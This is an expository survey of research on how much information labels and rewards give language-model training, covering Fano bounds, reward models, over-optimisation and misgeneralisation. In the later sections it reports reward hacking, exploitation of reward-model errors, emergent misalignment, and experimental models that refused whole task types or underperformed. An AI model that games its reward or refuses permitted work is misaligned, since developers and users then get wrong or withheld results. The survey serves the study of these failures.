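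After long training, adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with about 3.95 when all the weights were trained. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter, and these figures were still rising when training stopped. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of nearly equal size on the attention layers. At 2 bits per parameter, Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the information its rewards could supply.

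Tan and colleagues then compared how much of this capacity two kinds of training use. They trained the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised demonstrations or GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Both raised accuracy from 77 per cent to about 94 per cent. To measure memorisation, they calculated how much better each adapter predicted the training answers than similar unseen ones, then subtracted the corresponding gap for adapters trained on other additions. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and GRPO about 57. Both amounts are tiny compared with the adapter's capacity of several million bits.

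In a second task, they planted secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of those in eight-digit ones, but GRPO stored none. Under GRPO, the model never produced any of the eight-digit secrets, so it was never rewarded for them. There are about 90 million possible eight-digit secrets, so a random guess at one gives about 0.0000003 bits of information on average.

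On the two-digit secrets, GRPO also failed to use much of the information in its rewards. It made 1,536 attempts at each of the most frequent secrets and guessed each one correctly at most ten times. A learner that used its rewards fully would know a secret after one correct guess. For the secret that GRPO guessed correctly ten times, the code length fell by only about half a bit. Training can therefore extract far less than the maximum of one bit per attempt.

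### Selecting behaviour the model already has

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviours that are already likely, its effects should be visible in individual tokens. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with four reinforcement-trained versions of them. At each position in text written by the base model, they checked which token the trained version ranked highest. This token differed from the base model's top choice at 1 to 4 per cent of positions. Where the two differed, the trained model's token ranked about second on average in the base model's ordering and was nearly always in its top five. It fell outside the top five at no more than 0.12 per cent of all positions. The differences clustered where the base model was most uncertain.

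Akgül and colleagues also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This was bound to reproduce the trained model's accuracy exactly, because both models always chose their most likely token, so making every replacement produces the trained model's answer. In a more informative test, they made the replacement only where the base model was very uncertain. This changed 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens and matched the trained model's accuracy on one pair of models, came close on a second, and recovered a substantial part of the improvement on the other two.

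They next trained an adapter to imitate each reinforcement-trained model on 100 problems. Each adapter matched its model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks with 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the base model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is still at least about 19 million parameters, so this result is weaker evidence about the number of bits learned than the 13-parameter result.

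Their own training method gives a better count. It samples 20 attempts at each of 150 problems, keeps 50 problems on which the base model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and trains only at the uncertain positions. Marking each attempt right or wrong supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most 3,000 bits, not counting the validation problems used to choose settings. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 35.1 to 47.2 per cent. Two published models trained from the same base model with full reinforcement learning reached 41.0 and 48.5 per cent.

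One can read these results as encouraging for steering. A capable model may need only a few hundred bits to move to a better way of working, and a modest set of labels can supply them. The number of bits needed does not depend on how many parameters the model has.

The same results imply limits on what small corrections can do. A 208-bit adapter can select one of at most 2^208 changes, and the starting model and the adapter's fixed matrices determine what those changes are. Such an adapter could not reliably store even eight random eight-digit identifiers, which contain about 211 bits. It also could not store 500 unrelated exceptions to a rule if each takes ten bits to specify. A developer teaching those exceptions through yes/no labels would need at least 5,000 labels, because each label supplies at most one bit. A general change of style and a long list of exceptions can therefore require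 very different amounts of information, even if the developer considers them equally important.

### Bits per token and the value of a bit

Toby Ord makes a more pessimistic argument about rewards in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, each token provides up to about 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 bits later, once the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning on a long reasoning problem, a model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. On a million-token task, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

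Ord guesses that this makes reinforcement learning good at building deep skill in the areas a company trains on, but poor at producing the broad, unplanned improvements that came from pretraining. He cautions that the figures are upper limits, so they don't measure what a model learns. He also notes that scores for partial success could raise the limit, and that some bits are worth more to users than others.

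His ratio divides information by generated tokens, so it measures how much information a given amount of computing yields. A developer with 500 labels is short of feedback but may have plenty of computing time. The relevant figure for that developer is bits per feedback item, which doesn't depend on how long the model took to produce its answer.

Ord's last caution is the most serious objection to counting bits. The count measures how many alternatives the feedback excludes, but not how much those alternatives differ in behaviour. Choosing between the personas Alice and Bob takes one bit and changes nearly every answer, whereas memorising an eight-digit identifier takes 26 bits and changes one answer. Dwarkesh's essay makes a similar point in favour of reinforcement learning, whose few bits concern success at the task itself, while much of the information in pretraining concerns details of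 internet text. The essay adds that reinforcement learning provides these bits only once the model succeeds reasonably often. The objection doesn't affect the Fano bound, which gives a necessary number of bits but doesn't guarantee that the learner will get the right ones.

### Can more labels cross Cao's error floor?

Cao (2025) argues in the preprint *The Alignment Bottleneck* that more labels can't overcome the limits of the people who give them. Cao models feedback as a two-stage channel in which a person with a true aim U forms an internal judgement H about it and then expresses feedback Y. Each stage can lose information, so Y can carry no more information about U than the narrower stage lets through. Cao calls this limit the total capacity, C.

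Suppose U is one of M equally likely aims and every wrong guess counts as a full error. Fano's inequality then gives an error rate of at least

1 − (C + 1) / log2 M,

with C in bits. If there are 1,024 possible aims and the feedback carries 3 bits, the error rate is at least 1 − 4/10, or 60 per cent. The number of feedback items does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels cannot take the error below this floor unless the capacity rises or the set of aims shrinks.

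The conclusion follows from how the model sets up a decision. The learner acts on one context and one feedback signal, and the next signal concerns a newly drawn aim, so earlier signals carry no information about the present one. This could describe an assistant that meets a new user with every request and has a single remark to go on, but not a developer who collects thousands of labels about one behaviour and then trains a model that will act without any feedback on the new case.

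If the target stays fixed, n signals can carry up to nC information in total, and the lower limit on the error becomes 1 − (nC + 1)/log2 M. In the example, this limit falls from 60 per cent with one signal to 30 per cent with two and zero with three. The same fixed-target bound gave the minimum of about 4,800 noisy labels. A lower limit of zero does not guarantee success, but repeated noisy answers can beat a single one. For example, if eleven people each independently get a yes/no question wrong 25 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 3 per cent of the time.

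Cao pairs the lower bound with a PAC-Bayes upper bound that depends on the same capacity, C. With m feedback items, Cao limits the expected divergence from the prior to mC plus terms for what the context reveals about the aim, details of the sample that training absorbs, and how well the prior suits the training method. The PAC-Bayes bound divides this divergence by 2m and takes the square root, so the m in the first term cancels. Even if the other terms were zero, a penalty of √(C/2) would remain, with C measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). For one-bit feedback, this penalty is 59 percentage points at any sample size.

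The ceiling also weakens as the feedback improves, and becomes vacuous above about 2.9 bits per item. It doesn't account for information that accumulates about a single aim. If the aim is fixed, the feedback can reveal at most log2 M bits about it in total, so that part of the penalty would shrink as m grew.

Another part of the argument still holds. Cao divides what a model learns from feedback into information about people's aims and unrelated information about the sample. Once a model has learned everything the feedback contains about those aims, further training can only fit the unrelated information, including labellers' habits. Cao suggests that this could help explain why models flatter users or exploit flaws in a reward, but does not measure the capacity or either kind of information.

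*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) derives a similar floor for a setting where Cao's assumption is more natural. Each new task reaches the model through one prompt of limited capacity, and training on other tasks cannot recover what the prompt leaves out. In the paper's example, a patient's pain can have any value from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Patients with pain levels of 0.61 and 0.69 both report 7, so the model has to treat them alike even if they need different care.

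The example also shows that more feedback can fail to help even when the aim stays fixed. Repeated reports average out random errors but not rounding, because a patient who rounds to 7 will report 7 again. If two aims lead people to give the same answers equally often to every question the developer asks, no number of labels can distinguish them. A new question, such as whether the pain is above 0.65, could distinguish these two patients with one bit.

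## Preference data, reward models and optimisation against them

Preference training fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then optimises the language model against it. This can fail even when people compare answers honestly and consistently. Their comparisons may fit many different reward models, or the language model may learn to produce the few answers that an otherwise accurate reward model scores wrongly.

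### Estimating a reward from comparisons

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assigns a reward r to each answer and assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 5 gives it a 99.3 per cent chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every answer's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Developers pick the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate.

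*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the case where the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, such as the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is at most of order (1/γ)√(d/n) with high probability. For a layer with 4,096 features, √(d/n) is about 0.9 with 5,000 comparisons and 0.1 with about 410,000.

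This error counts only the directions in which the compared answers differ. If the answers in each pair are equally long, the comparisons do not limit the error in the weight for length.

The constant γ is the slope of the preference curve at the largest reward the class allows. Raising that reward from 1 to 5 raises 1/γ from about 5 to about 150, and the bound then requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Near-certain preferences show which answer is better but not by how much, because reward gaps of 5 and 7 will both usually produce 50 wins in 50 comparisons.

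For nonlinear rewards, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound never shrinks to zero, however many comparisons there are. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the term that does not shrink. Its theorem requires the comparisons to be informative about every parameter. With d parameters and n comparisons, this means that a d × d matrix built from n gradients, one for each comparison, must have no zero eigenvalue. The matrix has rank at most n, so the condition fails whenever there are more parameters than comparisons. A reward model with a billion trained weights would need at least a billion comparisons before the theorem applied.

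### Eluder dimension and comparisons chosen as learning proceeds

When a learner chooses its own comparisons, the relevant capacity measure is often the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some function in the class nearly agrees with the true function on all earlier inputs but clearly differs from it on that one. For linear rewards with d features, it is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. The eluder dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension. For example, if at most one of N answers is good and the rest are worthless, the class of possible rewards has VC dimension 1 but eluder dimension N, because any untried answer could be the good one.

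*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses a version of this measure to argue that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. In each round, the algorithm picks two answers that look good but whose reward gap is still uncertain, and a person chooses between them. After T rounds with linear rewards, the total reward lost by not always showing the best answer is of order d√T + κd³, ignoring logarithms. The first term matches the rate for direct rewards. The constant κ measures how flat the preference curve gets and has the same origin as 1/γ. Earlier results for linear rewards multiplied the main term by κ. The new analysis avoids this because the algorithm ends up comparing good answers with each other, where preferences are close to even and the curve is steepest.

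The equivalence holds only in the long run. If rewards range from −5 to 5, κ is over 22,000, and with ten features, κd³ stays the larger term until T reaches about 5 trillion. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may do much better, and it beat earlier methods in simulations of 2,000 rounds. The result also assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the learner chooses the comparisons, so it does not apply to a developer with a fixed dataset of past comparisons.

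### Margins and connected comparisons

A reward model with inaccurate scores can still rank answers correctly. If the true gap between two answers is 3 and the estimated gap is off by 2, the order survives. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this observation into a bound. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs ranked correctly is at least

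(share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − (constant × complexity) / (k² × connectivity).

The complexity term is a Rademacher complexity plus a confidence term, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For any two reward functions in the class, their average squared disagreement about reward gaps in the training pairs can be divided by the same quantity for the test pairs. The connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio across all choices of the two functions.

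Suppose people compare poems with poems and recipes with recipes, but never a poem with a recipe. Adding 10 to every poem's score does not change any prediction about these comparisons, but it can reverse every ranking of a poem against a recipe. If the test includes such mixed pairs, the connectivity is zero, and more comparisons within each group will not help to rank them.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four linear reward models on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection.

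| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP beat both safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF, even though PKU-SafeRLHF had only about a quarter of the connectivity. Four datasets are too few to show how well the measure predicts accuracy.

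The way developers build their pairs affects both the learned gaps and connectivity. Developers commonly sample N answers, mark the best as the winner and pair it with either the worst answer or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the learned gaps grow in proportion to N. If one answer ranks at the 90th percentile and another at the 50th, each extra candidate adds ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, to the gap. But connectivity can fall exponentially with N, because nearly every pair includes one of the top few answers, which leaves hardly any comparisons between two middling ones.

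A larger N therefore helps most when there are few comparisons. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. On real prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 matched the accuracy of 8,192 comparisons with N = 2, and a larger N never did worse than a smaller one.

The apparent fourfold saving in labels depends on how people find the best answer. The paper puts the effort at log2 N pairwise comparisons per item, or four when N = 16. But a knockout tournament among 16 answers has four rounds and 15 matches, so the 2,048 items would take 30,720 judgements. The saving is real only if a person can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as may be possible with images.

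### When no single reward fits

All these guarantees assume that one reward function explains everyone's choices. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50 per cent for each pair, so it is 20 points off however many comparisons it uses. Pukdee and colleagues prove in their first paper that, in general, the fit converges to the closest preferences a Bradley-Terry model can express. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 points when the model was correct and 6.6 points when it was not.

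Differences between groups of people are one source of such misfit. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) claims that these differences create a trilemma in which preference training cannot represent diverse values, be robust, and keep its data and computing needs manageable all at once. The paper's reason is that the work grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions of context.

The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with d if every combination of d yes/no traits can come with unrelated preferences. Comparisons from one group then carry no information about any other, as with the separate entries of the 1,024-input table. A population can be diverse without meeting this condition. Twenty traits define about a million groups, but if each trait shifts the reward weights by a fixed amount, 21 sets of weights describe them all. The sample-size argument therefore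 works when groups' preferences are unrelated, and whether real populations come close to this is an empirical question.

### Why a small average error does not steer an optimiser

Suppose a reward model is accurate on average over answers drawn from a distribution D, usually the answers of the model before training. Optimisation then produces a new policy π, which gives different probabilities to the same answers. Let e(y) be 1 if the reward model misjudges answer y and 0 otherwise. The error rate under the new policy is

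Σ π(y)e(y) = Σ (π(y)/D(y)) · D(y)e(y) ≤ C · Σ D(y)e(y),

where C, the coverage ratio, is the largest value of π(y)/D(y). The error under the new policy is therefore at most the coverage ratio times the error on the data.

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is drawn, so its probability of being the final pick is at most n times its probability in a single draw. If a reward model misjudges 1 per cent of answers and a developer uses it to pick the best of 64, this bound means it misjudges at most 64 per cent of the picks. Because the draws are independent, the limit falls to 1 − 0.99^64, or 47 per cent, which is the chance that at least one of the 64 answers is misjudged. The share of misjudged picks reaches that limit if the reward model gives a top score to every answer it misjudges.

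If the reward model's mistakes were unrelated to its scores, only 1 per cent of the picks would be wrong. Measuring accuracy on random answers cannot distinguish these two cases. To lower the coverage bound to 5 per cent, the developer would need an error rate below 0.08 per cent on ordinary answers. Confirming that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,800 held-out answers without a single mistake. Reinforcement learning can make an answer a million times more likely, and the bound then guarantees nothing unless the error rate is below one in a million.

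In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied how errors in a learned reward function affect the final policy. They measure regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best one, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies. One of their results is that if every action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough reward error guarantees low regret.

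However, the error has to be smaller than any test could confirm. For a single prompt, an average error of ε allows an error of ε/p on an answer with probability p, so ε must be small compared with the probability of the rarest answer. At about one bit per token, a typical 500-token answer has a probability of around 2^−500.

Their negative result fixes the error ε first. If a policy has high regret and its actions make up less than ε of the data, then some reward model has an average error of at most ε, as a fraction of the reward's range, and still ranks that policy as optimal. One such model matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's actions, which it gives the maximum reward. Those actions make up less than ε of the data, so the average error stays below ε. Language models easily meet the condition, because most prompts have terrible answers that almost never occur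 in the data.

The theorem proves that such a reward model exists, but not that training will find it. It resembles the no-free-lunch theorem in this respect. Experiments are needed to measure how often the mismatch occurs.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the "true" reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the true reward.

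The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. If s is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, the true reward followed these formulas, with constants α and β fitted separately for each method:

- s(α − βs) for best-of-n sampling
- s(α − β ln s) for reinforcement learning

The first curve peaks at s = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at s = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-n formula, fitted using n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

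Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicted other internal results. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the true reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The size of the policy mattered little, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same divergence.

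Ordinary noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. If each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of every apparent improvement would be real, and the true reward would never decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or a different cause. Errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, as in the best-of-64 example, would produce a fall.

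Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the language model on the comparisons themselves, using its own probabilities as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not prevent over-optimisation.

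Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and propose one. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the improvement in true reward grew roughly as

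√(min(ln M, K)).

This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in every setting tested, including those with noisy labels.

Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even someone who knew each answer's exact reward could not, on average, do better than the best of 2M draws, about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. This limit is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40 per cent.

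The ceiling assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. A reward model that generalises could in principle exceed it, so the close fit to real reward models is somewhat surprising. The theory also suggests that the divergence K should grow like ln M, because optimising further has no more information to use and risks exploiting errors.

### Pessimism, penalties and fresh comparisons

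One remedy is to distrust scores based on little data. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, answer C is one unit worse, and people have compared A with B many times but B with C only once. C has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood fit gives C the highest reward the class allows, and the policy picks C. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27, however many times people compare A with B. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove a similar result for four answers, with an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

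A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. C's single lucky win leaves its lowest plausible reward far below those of A and B, so the learner avoids it. For linear rewards, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that the loss shrinks as √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Covering the best policy is a much weaker requirement than covering every policy an optimiser might find. Exact pessimism is impractical for neural networks, so developers have to approximate it.

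The usual approximation is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A KL penalty also does not cap the coverage ratio, because it limits the average log-ratio rather than the largest ratio. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent is a 10,000-fold increase, but it can produce a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. Best-of-64 sampling has a larger divergence, about 3.2 nats, but a coverage ratio of at most 64. Fluri and colleagues show that error-regret mismatch can persist under such penalties too.

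Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because they measure the reward model's error on the answers the policy now gives. Picking the best of two answers six times in succession, each time from the previous round's policy, amounts to picking the best of 64 if the scores stay the same. Suppose the developer instead collects new comparisons before each round and keeps the error at 1 per cent on the current policy's answers. The coverage ratio is then 2 in each round, and the latest reward model misjudges at most 2 per cent of the final picks instead of up to 47 per cent. The price is six rounds of labelling. (Choosing which answers to compare can lower it.)

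### The generation-verification argument

Training a reward model on comparisons and then optimising the language model against it often works better than training the language model on the comparisons directly. This happens even though neither the reward model nor sampling more answers from the language model can add information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2026, tries to explain why.

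The paper first proves that the two approaches end up with the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. In the experiments, however, the two did not tie. Pythia models learned to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged how often their summaries beat human-written ones. In online DPO, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries for each prompt, and the language model then trained on the best and worst of them.

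| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Then DPO on the comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Then online DPO instead | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO followed by online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of ordinary DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2 per cent, so extra training steps do not account for the difference. All the methods used the same human feedback.

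The paper's preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. If the right reward model is simple, few comparisons are enough to find it. Reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, and these are a small subset of all policies.

If the reward model were one of the 26,632 three-fact functions, for example, and each function led to one policy, training could return at most 26,632 policies, however many the language model could represent. The number of comparisons needed would then depend on the reward model's complexity, not the language model's.

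In the experiments, however, the reward model had the same architecture as the policy plus one extra layer, so it could represent very complicated rewards. Any simplicity must therefore come from training favouring simple rewards, which is harder to demonstrate than a limit on which rewards the model can represent. The paper claims only that it found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives it tested, such as better regularisation or a computational benefit from sampling.

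A narrower search also helps only if the simple reward is the right one. "Longer is better" is a very simple reward, and its optimal policies write as much as possible. In the direct-alignment experiments, models with less capacity extrapolated most strongly from simple features such as length.

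## Rare and uncovered cases that feedback leaves open

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes a coverage problem for reward models. The same problem applies to every kind of feedback, even when people label honestly and no optimiser searches for mistakes. When a system is used a billion times, even very rare situations come up often.

### Rare situations in a random sample

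If a situation occurs in one in a million prompts, a random sample of 100,000 prompts will miss it with probability (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90 per cent. A developer would need about 3 million random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once.

The same arithmetic limits what tests of a finished model can show. A model that fails on a share p of prompts passes n random trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. A model at that limit would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. These limits assume that graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles.

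Rare situations also add up. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated kinds of rare situation, each making up one in a million prompts. A set of 100,000 random prompts will include about 95 of these kinds and miss the other 905. In a billion uses, the missing kinds will occur about 905,000 times.

A developer who can sort prompts into kinds can estimate the share of prompts that belong to missing kinds. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once divided by the number of prompts. In this example, about 90 kinds appear once, so the estimate is 0.09 per cent, which matches the true share. But the developer cannot tell from the estimate what the missing kinds are or how the model should handle them.

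### Models that tie on held-out data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested how far developers can rely on a learner's preference among functions to settle cases the feedback does not cover. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar error on new data from the training distribution. Held-out data from that distribution cannot distinguish these predictors, so a developer who tests only on such data gets an arbitrary one of them.

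Suppose facts 3 and 7 always agree in the requests that people label for the ten-fact learner. Then the rules "follow fact 3" and "follow fact 7" have the same error on the training set and on any held-out set from the same source, however large. But they give opposite answers whenever the two facts disagree.

To find such ties in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same data and changed only arbitrary details, such as the random seed. After checking that the copies did equally well on held-out data, they put them through three kinds of stress test:

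- Stratified tests compare performance across parts of the test set, such as images of people with different skin types.
- Shifted tests use data that differ in a specific way from the training data, such as noisier images.
- Contrastive tests change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not.

The copies behaved differently under stress in every application tested, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. These differences matter because every copy should have had the same fault if the training data had favoured a bad rule over the right one. D'Amour and colleagues describe such a fault in a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect information that is not in the image, so the most accurate predictor for such data has to use it. In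 an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a predictor with the right behaviour may be just as accurate, so choosing it need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

Comparing copies finds only the ties that training breaks differently between runs. A learner strongly biased toward one rule will learn that rule every time, even if it is wrong. In the two-persona experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues trained with five random seeds, and reinforcement learning selected Alice each time. Comparing the five models would have revealed no disagreement, although all of them refused every question under tag B.

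### Goals that coincide during training

In reinforcement learning, two goals can fit the feedback about equally well. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it stays capable in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing an unintended goal. Langosco et al. (2022) and Shah et al. (2022) gave examples. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates it with a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese.

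Their first theorem shows when this is possible. Suppose rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible average. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most 1 per cent of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner can meet that standard, because it loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others. If the cheese is elsewhere in nearly every maze after deployment, the same mouse fails nearly every time. The theorem does not account for the learner's preferences, so it does not estimate how likely this failure is.

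A different training objective, minimising worst-case regret, removes the problem in principle. A policy's regret in a maze is its shortfall from the best possible reward there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an adversary that picks the mazes where the policy's regret is largest, while the learner tries to minimise that regret. Because the policy can see the maze, some policy has zero regret in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, including any it meets later. In grid-world experiments, methods based on this idea misgeneralised less often than ordinary training on random mazes, but they did not eliminate the problem.

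The guarantee covers only mazes that the adversary can generate, and it holds only if the reward is correct in each of them. An adversary that cannot produce a maze with the cheese away from the corner cannot correct the mouse.

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models with the same weakness. One model handled six types of task, and after reinforcement learning on three of them, it refused the other three. Another model saw questions marked with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 questions improved its answers for 2025 but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions fixed the problem only for 2026, so a developer who kept collecting fresh feedback would always have been a year behind.

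After training, the two-persona model's accuracy under tag A was within about two percentage points of the original model's accuracy before the researchers added the personas, so these failures did not come from a lack of ability.

Other fine-tuning experiments have produced unwanted behaviour without planted personas. Training a language model on a narrow domain can make it broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes and reward hacking among the training data that produce it. It also cites Qi and colleagues' 2023 finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In both cases, the model's behaviour changed on requests that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

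### Does finite sampling make reward hacking inevitable?

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (AAAI), Nayebi (2026) argues that failures in rare situations are unavoidable. Nayebi models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the real one and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected values for each objective differ by at most ε.

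For some objectives and starting beliefs, N agents must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits to agree on M objectives to within ε, whatever their computing power. With ten objectives, 100 agents, ε = 0.01 and a constant of one, that is about 660,000 bits. The number grows linearly with the number of objectives, so it becomes impractical only if the list of values is enormous. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list.

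The result on rare states concerns agents with limited computing power, which have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi shows that if two agents' beliefs can differ by as little as ν, in some cases they need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send the first message. This is because, as with the one-in-a-million prompt, when the beliefs differ only about a state with probability ν, the samples look alike until that state turns up.

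Nayebi then sets ν to about e^(−D), which makes the number of samples needed exponential in the number of states, or about 485 million for 20 states. The figure is so large because the chosen state is so rare, not because of the number of states. If the 20 states were equally likely, 59 samples would include any particular one with 95 per cent probability.

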